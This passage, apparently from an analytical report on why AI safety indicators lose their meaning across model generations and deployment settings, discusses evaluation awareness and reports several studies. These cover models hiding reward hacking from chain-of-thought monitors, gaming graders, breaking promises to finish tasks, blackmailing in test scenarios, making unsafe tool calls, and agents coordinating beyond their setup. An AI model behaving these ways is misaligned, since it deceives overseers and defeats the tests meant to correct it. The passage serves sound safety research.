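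A more direct remedy for saturation is to add harder questions. On a hundred questions of difficulty 4, a model with an ability of 4 would again score 50%, and one more unit of ability would again raise its score by 23 points. OpenAI did something similar with ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

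The rebuilt test can separate strong models again, but the old test's validation doesn't carry over, because there is no record of what outcomes follow a score of 39% on the new one. Part of the drop may also come from removing questions that were in the model's training data, so the two scales may differ in more than difficulty. To relate scores on the two versions, testers would have to run older models on the new one as well.

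Judging difficulty is also hard. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a four-tier set of hacking challenges on real software and hardware.

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The graded tiers separate the two models well, and stronger models could still score higher on them. But Sol did no worse on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels did not match what was difficult for that model. The elite tier can't yet separate the two models because both scored zero, and those scores can't be used to predict when a model will first succeed.

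Zero Energy shows how hard it is to set a new test at the right difficulty. Sol never solved it and both Astra models always did, so none of the three had an intermediate success rate, which would have been more informative. Testers can still learn more from it by recording effort. Zorz reports a median cost per success of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, a difference that the success rates don't show. Esposito and Zhang's model assumes that replacement questions will become more expensive at an accelerating rate, because few experts can write them. That assumption is at least consistent with Zero Energy, a network that took five months of work and was solved on first use.

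### Models that recognise tests

Harder questions don't solve the problem of a model that behaves differently because it recognises the test. Evaluation awareness is the ability to recognise a test, whether or not the model then changes its behaviour. A little algebra shows why the two need separate measurement. Let r be the share of test tasks that a model takes for tests and f the share of real tasks that it wrongly takes for tests. It misbehaves at rate m₁ when it believes it is in a test and at rate m₀ when it doesn't. If the tasks are otherwise alike, then:

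measured rate = r × m₁ + (1 − r) × m₀  
production rate = f × m₁ + (1 − f) × m₀  
measured rate − production rate = (r − f) × (m₁ − m₀)

The production rate is how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The distortion is zero if the model can't tell tests from real use, or if it behaves the same in both.

For example, suppose m₀ is 2%, m₁ is 0.5% and the model never mistakes real use for a test. If r rises from 20% to 80% between generations, the measured rate falls from 1.7% to 0.8%. This measurement shift makes misbehaviour appear to have halved, while the production rate is still 2%.

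*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined whether models' ability to recognize tests grows with size, in 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers recorded the internal activations at every layer on prompts that resembled either tests or ordinary use. They used the average difference between the two groups of activations as a direction, known as a probe, to sort 400 other prompts into the two types.

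They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5, they found that the signal grew with model size along what they call a power law, and they propose using this law to forecast the awareness of larger models.

That forecast needs more support. The main analysis left out the Qwen family, whose models did not show the increase. Of the four families it kept, only Gemma contributes more than two named sizes. Larger models usually have more layers, so choosing each model's best layer gives the larger ones more chances of a high score. Most importantly, a probe shows that the activations contain information about the test, but not that the model uses it.

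*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader set of experiments on 37 open models from seven families, using the same general probing method and the same source of labelled prompts. The highest probe score, 0.86, came from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with a simple relationship between probe score and model size.

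The 37 models also classified chat transcripts as tests or real use, and 24 beat chance. The best reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for humans in earlier work. A tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17.

Much of this apparent recognition was sensitivity to format. When the researchers varied a prompt's format independently of its purpose, the best score fell to 0.62. The score of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fell from 0.68 to 0.51, about chance. A developer could presumably make that model worse at recognizing tests just by making the tests look less like benchmark questions.

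Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the response, which fits the usual worry that models behave better when tested. Surprisingly, it fell slightly further, to 12.2%, when they were told that the situation was real. On average, mentioning either kind of stakes seems to have made these models more careful.

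Averages hide large differences between models. Qwen2-7B complied 30 percentage points more often when the prompt presented the situation as hypothetical. Of 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a statistically significant effect.

To test controllability, the researchers altered the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Pushing them towards "deployment" made the model safer, and pushing them towards "evaluation" made it comply with more harmful requests. The success rate of these requests changed by up to 7.5 percentage points, and random pushes of the same size had no such effect. If this reflects how the model responds when it recognises a test on its own, m₁ is higher than m₀, and a safety test would overstate how often the model complies with harmful requests in production.

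Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of awareness and behaviour across the models, and only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. Models that were better at classifying transcripts were less affected by the framing of harmful requests (−0.79), and model size did not explain this correlation. The probe signal was almost unrelated to success at classifying transcripts (−0.11), so growth in the quantity that the scaling study measured need not mean growth in r. With only 32 to 36 models per comparison, the study could have missed moderate correlations. The models were also all small by frontier standards, and more capable ones may show stronger correlations.

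Recognition alone therefore doesn't show that a score is distorted, or in which direction. A high r is a reason to measure m₁ − m₀. If r rises and f doesn't, any existing difference in behaviour will distort the score more than it used to. OpenAI has compared recognition in evaluations with recognition in real traffic, which bears on r and f.

For transfer, a change in the distortion matters more than its size. If a test has always understated misbehaviour by the same amount, the relationship fitted on older models already accounts for it. A developer can check for a change by giving old and new models matched prompts that differ only in how much they resemble a test. The developer would have to repeat this check for each new model, because the effects Nayan and colleagues found varied widely between models.

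## How new training methods change what an indicator means

A developer can also invalidate an indicator by changing how it trains its models, even if the indicator involves no test.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has advantages as an indicator because the developer knows the figure early and a model can't lower it by underperforming. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶.

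For a language model, a common approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Compute tracked ability well while most gains came from larger runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. With a fixed training recipe, prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute rises, and scores on most tests improved as the error fell. But this relationship depended on the recipe, which developers have since changed.

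Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, or RL, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for each token. By the formula, pretraining it on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a third of the EU threshold and about 3% of California's. Reflection AI then ran RL for four weeks on 10,500 chips, and the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Its ability kept improving as RL compute increased, with no sign of a plateau.

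How much compute the RL adds depends on the length of the attempts. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes about six, so attempts averaging 50,000 tokens would add roughly 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations. If they averaged 180,000 tokens, the RL would have used about as much compute as pretraining. Beam stays below the EU threshold in both cases, not counting a middle stage of training, although Reflection AI describes Beam's reasoning as frontier-level.

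SB 53 counts compute from fine-tuning and RL towards its threshold, as well as compute from the original training run. That makes the count more complete, but an operation used for RL may add much more or less ability than one used for pretraining, so two models with the same total can differ widely in what they can do.

Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 10²⁶ operations to train and uses 100 billion parameters per token. Generating a trillion tokens with it takes about 2 × 10²³ operations, and training a student with 10 billion parameters on them takes another 0.6 × 10²³. The recitals of the AI Act count synthetic data generation toward training compute, but the total is still under 3% of the EU threshold. The student will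 usually be weaker than its teacher, but it may be much stronger than a model trained from scratch with the same compute.

Training-compute thresholds do not count any of the computation a model uses to reason for longer after it is trained. The simulated network attacks allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, that is about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is negligible compared with a training run but may still determine whether the attack succeeds.

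All of this is concept shift. Even if a developer counts its operations perfectly, 10²⁵ of them now correspond to more ability, and probably more risk, than they did when pretraining was nearly the whole process. The thresholds are still useful as a simple filter for deciding which models to examine first. The EU's version also allows for mistakes, since a developer can contest the presumption and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the line. But the Commission can only designate such a model if someone has noticed that it is dangerous, which takes an indicator other than compute.

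### A penalty on written reasoning

Training compute became a less informative indicator as a side effect of better methods. An indicator can lose its meaning faster if training acts on it directly.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a model might edit the unit tests that check its code. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, showed that a second model monitoring o3-mini could be far better at catching reward hacking when it read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. This worked even when the monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini.

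The OpenAI researchers tried penalising models whenever their reasoning revealed a hack. They found that mild pressure could help, but under heavier pressure the models kept hacking and their reasoning stopped revealing it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds a case from an existing training run rather than a purpose-built experiment. The run was small and not part of any production model, and its reward process had access to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), solution features associated with reward hacking rose by 26% over training, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

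To turn these figures into counts, suppose the model hacked 100 tasks in a fixed batch at the start, and that hacks then rose by 26%, as the telltale features did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |

Mentioned hacks fell by about 10%, while total hacks rose by 26%. An analyst who counted only the mentioned hacks and assumed that the unmentioned share was still 11.2% would estimate a total of 90 and wrongly conclude that hacking had declined. Counting words would suggest an even larger decline.

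The indicator moved in the opposite direction to the risk because training rewarded both hacking and keeping quiet about it. Suppose a successful hack earns 1 point, an honest failure earns 0, and a grader deducts 0.5 when it sees a hack mentioned. Hacking openly then earns 0.5 and hacking silently earns 1, so training makes both more common than honest failure but favours silence. The penalty would have reduced hacking only if it had been large enough to cancel the gain and the model could not have avoided it by staying silent. This is a clear case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people make it a target.

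Google also did a comparison run that hid the reasoning from the reward process. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This makes it unlikely that they disappeared from the other run for an unrelated reason, such as models writing more tersely as training goes on. Both runs were small, however, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a full production run.

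This is measurement shift, because the same amount of hacking now produces a lower reading. The reading can be corrected by measuring the new share of silent hacks, but that requires finding hacks without relying on the reasoning. Google could do this because the solutions contained signs of hacking. Subtler misbehaviour may leave no such signs.

The problem can also pass from one model to the next. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents in which Anthropic accidentally exposed written reasoning to training pressure. If a developer uses such a model's reasoning to start a later model's training, Redwood Research notes, the later model could partly inherit the habit of obscuring its reasoning. An indicator based on that reasoning could then understate risk even if the developer kept training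 pressure off the new model's reasoning entirely. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its risk report, so the incidents did less damage to the company's safety case than they might have.

A model's ability to control what its reasoning contains matters as well as training pressure, and some models are better at this than others. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at it and scores higher than all current models on a benchmark for it. The benchmark didn't exist when the model came out, so anyone who relied on the model's written reasoning at the time was assuming that its control over that reasoning was limited, which nobody had measured.

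### Training on cases that resemble the test

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which a model works for a fictional company, has a goal, and discovers an unethical way to pursue that goal or avoid being shut down. In the best-known scenario, it can blackmail an engineer.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of reducing such misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The original model's rate was 22%.

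The researchers first trained the model on dilemmas similar to those in the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of these, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and trained on those. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with added instructions to be open and careful about rules, and removed the instructions before training. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation instead of only declining to misbehave. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1%.

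This training did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits, which covered other situations. Anyone who had only the test results would have concluded that the problem was almost solved. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect "without substantially reducing misalignment in general".

They got a different result from conversations that looked much less like the test. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant has no tempting action to take itself. About 3 million tokens of these conversations produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit.

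Two versions of the same model had about the same low score on the test but behaved differently elsewhere, so an analyst could not have distinguished them by the score alone. To interpret the score, the analyst would have to know what the developer had trained the model on, and outsiders rarely know this.

In a production example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those dilemmas. Anyone who had validated the blackmail test on earlier models would have badly overestimated how much safer Sonnet 4.5 was. Opus 4.5 also scored zero on these tests, and its score was better evidence of safety than Sonnet 4.5's.

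Even a description of the training data may be too coarse. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. A model trained on the data without that step misbehaved 19% of the time, compared with about 1% for a model trained on the rewritten answers. Both datasets consist of ethical advice and would probably have the same label in a public report.

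The audits are also artificial tests. They show that the improvement did not spread to other tests, but they do not measure how often either model would cause harm in real use. The researchers also compared many datasets by their scores on the three dilemmas and kept developing the ones that did well. This selection can inflate the scores even if no training example resembles the dilemmas, because a dataset that wins many comparisons does so partly by luck. The effect is much weaker than that of training directly on the dilemmas, but it is a reason to keep at least one audit out of the selection process.

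### Siding with the grader

Good behaviour in a test can also depend on what the model has learned about grading in general. A model that does what its developers intend will act the same as a model that does whatever it expects a grader to reward, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. A test can distinguish them only if the intended behaviour differs from the behaviour the model expects to be rewarded.

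Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to do that. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents stated that OpenAI's automated grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred another. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. If R is the rate at which a copy writes in a given style, the measure is:

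gap = log-odds of R (grader prefers the style, users don't) − log-odds of R (users prefer the style, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preferred style over the users'. Reversing the preferences cancels out any general bias towards one style. The grader's preference conflicts with the users' because a helpful model might otherwise adopt the grader's style, assuming users would like it too. The model learns about these preferences in training rather than from the prompt because it might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt, or recognise the prompt as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants.

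Højmark and colleagues mainly studied OpenAI's o3, using four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one RL run that trained only capabilities, with no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints in every pairing that included it. The gap changed comparatively little in the other pairings, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to all authorities.

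Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also ran a version about honesty. In this task, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool but can complete the job only by using it.

| What the documents say the grader rewards | Early checkpoint breaks promise | Late checkpoint breaks promise |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise are about twice as high in the first row as in the second for the early checkpoint, and about 68 times as high for the late one. The pattern also appeared in another task, which involved falsifying reports.

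Which checkpoint looks safer depends on the row. On a test that the model associates with grading for honesty, the rate of broken promises would fall over training from 24% to 9%. When the model expects a reward for finishing the job, the same training more than doubled the rate. If real use mixed the two situations, the late checkpoint would break fewer promises than the early one only if at least three-quarters of cases were of the first kind. A developer that had validated its honesty test on early checkpoints could not tell from the test scores that broken promises had become more common in the second situation.

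The percentages don't describe the version of o3 that people used, because these checkpoints lacked safety training and the documents made honesty more prominent. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate substantially. Most of the tasks were short, and the evidence for a rise was mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations. Most importantly, the results come from one run of one model family.

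Evidence from other models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. In a test of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. *why do models task game* reports that beliefs about oversight and about the grader's ability affect whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because the method needed a lot of adjustment to work reliably. But the simplest reading is that RL has this effect on some models and not others.

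Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to establish what an indicator means. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that reasoning about feedback and oversight became more common in alignment tests, capability tests and games. It warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in what models write.

### Why some traits spread during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework for predicting which training runs will have this effect. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

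*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach, using an equation that the geneticist George Price devised for evolution. In its simplest form it is:

change in average trait = Cov(w, s) / average w

Here s is how strongly an output shows the trait, and w is the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with the trait tend to have higher factors. Suppose half of a model's outputs show the trait, and the average factor is 1.1 for those outputs and 0.9 for the rest. The covariance is 0.05 and the overall average factor is 1, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 55% in one step.

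According to the equation, a trait can spread even if the grader doesn't reward the trait itself. In the paper's simplest experiment, reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the researchers had made an otherwise unrelated trait correlate with that quality. The trait spread along with the quality, and the equation's predictions closely matched the observed curves. Because the researchers could calculate every term exactly in this toy system, the result confirms the mechanism but gives little idea of how well anyone could forecast a full-sized training run.

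Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, at a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. In a hypothetical run with 10,000 training steps spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced at most 1,000 times, while a strategy that works in all of them can be reinforced 10,000 times. With 1,000 environments, the trick can be reinforced at most 10 times, so the general strategy's advantage grows from tenfold to a thousandfold.

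This can be true even though Kutasov and colleagues found that variety helps. They added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to safety training that had consisted mostly of simple chats, and misbehaviour on the dilemma tests fell faster. Varied training favours general strategies, which include both following good principles and guessing what the grader wants. Either would lower the misbehaviour score on the dilemmas, so we can't tell from the improvement which one the training produced. Telling them apart would take something like the experiment with reversed preferences.

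If the prediction is right, a developer could change what its safety scores mean just by adding environments, even if compute and what each grader rewards stay the same. No one has yet shown this in successive production models.

### Which stage of training matters

If RL often changed behaviour this much, almost every new model would need fresh validation, but Google DeepMind has evidence that the effect is smaller in its own models. Its interpretability team started with pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and applied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. The team then compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through the remaining training stages, including RL.

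The comparison covered behaviour in ethical dilemmas, awareness of being tested, refusals of harmless requests and unsafe answers to harmful ones. It also used a programming task in which the model could cheat on a timing test, and 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The two versions were very similar on all of these. Most of the safety-relevant properties therefore seem to come from pretraining and fine-tuning, which the team had not expected.

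The team doesn't extend the claim to other model families and notes that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. It also warns that many of the behaviours its automated graders flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms. These would affect both versions about equally and so make them look more alike than they are.

Similar averages are also compatible with the o3 results. The Gemini comparison measured how often each behaviour occurred under ordinary test conditions, whereas Højmark and colleagues measured how much behaviour changed when beliefs about the grader changed. Suppose one model misbehaves in 20% of cases regardless of its beliefs, and another misbehaves in 2% of cases under one belief and 38% under another. If the test evokes each belief half the time, both average 20%. The natural way to resolve the disagreement would be to run the experiment with reversed preferences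 on the two versions of Gemini, but nobody has published this.

Fine-tuning examples often come from earlier models. If those models were trained with RL, some of its effects could reach the new model through the examples and would appear in the comparison as effects of fine-tuning.

Results from Beam fall in between. Reflection AI found that the fine-tuned checkpoint was informative about alignment-related behaviours in the later model, but that RL could dramatically change how common those behaviours were. Setting a threshold requires knowing how common a behaviour will be, so a checkpoint that predicts only which behaviours will appear is not enough.

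The answer affects where a developer should draw the line between generations. If fine-tuning determines behaviour, a developer can reasonably use one validation for all models that share a fine-tuning mixture and repeat it when the mixture changes. The o3 results suggest a much stricter rule. The honesty task gave opposite results about whether the early or late checkpoint was safer, even though both came from the same run of the same model, which most analysts would count as one generation.

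## How new deployment settings change what an indicator means

The early and late o3 checkpoints had different weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An indicator's meaning can also change while the weights stay the same, if people change how the model is deployed.

### A reading belongs to a whole system

A test never measures a model alone. It measures a model with a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), a scaffold that supplies tools and memory, a limit on time or tokens, some safeguards and a person or program making the requests. The probability that matters therefore has one more condition:

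P(outcome | reading, generation, setting)

Validation estimates this for one setting. Anyone who applies the result elsewhere is assuming that the setting makes no difference.

A change in safeguards is the simplest case. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran six frontier models with and without software that blocks forbidden tool calls. The software did not detectably change how often models attempted such calls, but all six leaked less information when it was on. The same attempt rate therefore means more harm in a product without the software.

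Outsiders often can't tell which setting a published score describes. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed public documentation from 13 providers and found that no provider's documentation fully connects a safety evaluation to the system users reach, which may also change without notice.

### Longer tasks

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each action, and one such action is enough to cause the outcome. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in n actions is:

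P(failure) = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

This is about 1% over 10 actions, 10% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. The per-action reading is still correct, but the risk per task is more than 60 times as high in the longest tasks as in the shortest. This is concept shift, and the formula corrects for it only if failures really are independent. Other assumptions agree with it over 10 actions and then diverge:

| Assumption | Risk over 10 actions | Risk over 1,000 actions |
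|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, 0.1% per action | 1% | 63% |
| The rate doubles after the first 100 actions | 1% | 85% |
| One task in ten has a 1% rate, the rest have none | 1% | 10% |
| The rate falls steadily as the task goes on | 1% | 15% |

A ten-action test can't distinguish these cases. In the third row, failures are correlated because they cluster in a few bad tasks. Tasks still average one harmful action each, as in the first row, but nine in ten have none and the rest have about ten each.

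There is some evidence that errors in long tasks are not always independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the simple task of keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made, though models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect. Safety instructions can also be lost during a long task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, notes that an agent that compresses its history to save space may drop constraints that have not yet come up. The survey treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption rather than a confirmed law, and finds that long tasks tend to go either fine or badly wrong.

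Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate fitted agents' results on research-engineering tasks quite well. Nine months later, Ord dropped that assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. In the newer model, the cumulative failure rate grows with task length raised to a power of about 0.6, the figure used for the last row of the table. Clustering could produce the same pattern, because the tasks that go longest without a failure are mostly the safe ones. These data concern failing at a task, not misbehaving during it, so the 15% is only an illustration. Ord also warns that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 on how long a task can be before success drops below 99%, and safety estimates need the most precision when failures are rare.

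Error correction can cancel the effect of length. If a checker catches 99 of every 100 harmful actions in time, the independent risk over 1,000 actions falls from 63% to 1%. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, corrected errors by voting. They split a puzzle into more than a million single moves and sampled answers for each move until one answer led by k votes. If each sample is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, then:

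P(correct move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and k at 4, the chance of any error in a million moves is about 1%, and the system finished without an error.

Voting also relies on agents making independent errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that agents often share training data and fail in the same ways. If a shared misconception lowers the chance that a single vote is correct to 40%, requiring a four-vote lead reduces the chance of choosing the correct move to 16%.

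Error correction raises the risk of misuse. In the earlier 32-step example, a 90% success rate per step gave only a 3% chance of completing the attack. If the attacker could vote on every step until one answer led by three votes, the formula would give 96%. That increase would come entirely from the scaffold, though few real attacks allow a vote at every step.

### Tool access

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a refusal in chat carries over to actions. Its 2,304 prompts covered finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three: a chat request, a version with tools available, and a version with tools and extra pressure. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as those that skipped a required approval.

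Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-14B both refused about three-quarters of the harmful requests in chat. When given tools and put under no extra pressure, Llama made an unsafe tool call on 23% of the requests it had refused in chat, and Qwen did so on 52%. Across all five models, this rate ranged from 10% to 52%. Models with similar chat refusal rates can therefore pose very different risks as agents.

Command R 7B has the lowest figure, but this offers limited reassurance because the model rarely called tools. It did so on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, its rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal rose from 8% to 18%.

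A new deployment setting can change the probability of a harmful act at a given refusal score. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with tools still hold most of the information that a request is harmful but apply a different threshold for refusing. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone told the model to use it.

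Wording explains some of the gap Gupta and colleagues found, because their tool prompts named specific tools and their chat prompts did not. But wording is also part of the setting, and a deployer can change a system prompt in an afternoon. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiments, changing the system prompt moved the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and 57 in the most sensitive.

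### Larger inference budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the sample had only 12 problems and the gains varied widely. On HealthBench, a medical test, a much larger budget increase improved scores by 0.3 points. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

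If testers increase their budget, the same model gets a higher score. This measurement shift means that thresholds set on the old scores no longer fit. If only users increase their budget, the score stays the same while the risk it is meant to indicate grows, which is concept shift.

A fixed correction for small budgets would not solve this. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while newer ones generally kept improving, so a correction estimated on old models would be too small for new ones. The budget can also change how models rank. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test of finding and fixing software flaws, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 trails other models on a small cost budget and can come first on a large one.

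Feedback also affects how much repeated attempts help. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, repeated attempts added 25 points when models learned whether each answer was correct and 9 when they didn't. Attackers often get this feedback because they can see whether an exploit worked.

### Many agents

In many products, one model (the principal) splits up a task and delegates the pieces to another (the subordinate). *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 harmful tasks, first with each model working alone and then with the same model as both principal and subordinate.

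| Model | Carried out in full, alone | Carried out in full, delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 37% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31% | 78% |

Qwen was the safest of the six models when tested alone but the second most dangerous when tested in a pair. Delegation made Claude safer because its principal refused more often. No single adjustment would convert the solo scores into the delegated ones, so both the level and the slope of the relationship between them change.

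The experiment overstates how much of this increase is due to delegation. The principals worked under a deadline or similar pressure, but the single models did not. The delegated column also includes every case where the subordinate fully carries out what it receives, even if the principal has already removed the harmful part. GPT-5 passed on harmful intent in only 2% of tasks, so much of its 37% may be fairly harmless. DeepSeek passed it on in 65%, so its increase is much harder to explain this way.

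The way agents are connected also matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared 260 configurations and found that errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked without a central check and 4.4 when they had one. Agents may also form connections that nobody planned. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that found one another and coordinated, although OpenAI had set them to work independently.

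*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe pair, so evaluating them separately isn't enough. It also shows that a group of agents is formally one bigger agent, so a tester can evaluate the group as a unit.

### Different users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which members of the public worked through medical scenarios with either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or with their usual sources. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as those of the people using models. Nature Asia (2026) adds that participants often gave the models incomplete or wrong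 information, and that neither benchmarks nor simulated users had predicted the result. These models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a medical knowledge score is still of little use for predicting outcomes without a measurement of how people use the model.

A change in who uses a model can be enough to change what an indicator means. Suppose a model's advice is unsafe for 1% of ordinary users and 10% of vulnerable ones. If the vulnerable share grows from 5% to 30%, the overall rate rises from 1.5% to 3.7%. An analyst who knows the rate for each group can correct for this by reweighting, but most tests don't provide those rates because the grader sees only the conversation. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), safety scores fell when graders knew the user's circumstances, and they fell most for highly vulnerable users.

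### Systems that learn after release

Pre-release testing normally assumes that the weights are fixed and that each session starts fresh. Many products already break the second assumption by storing notes about earlier conversations and adding them to later ones. A model tested with an empty memory may therefore behave differently after months with one user. The weights don't change, and the operator can delete a bad note.

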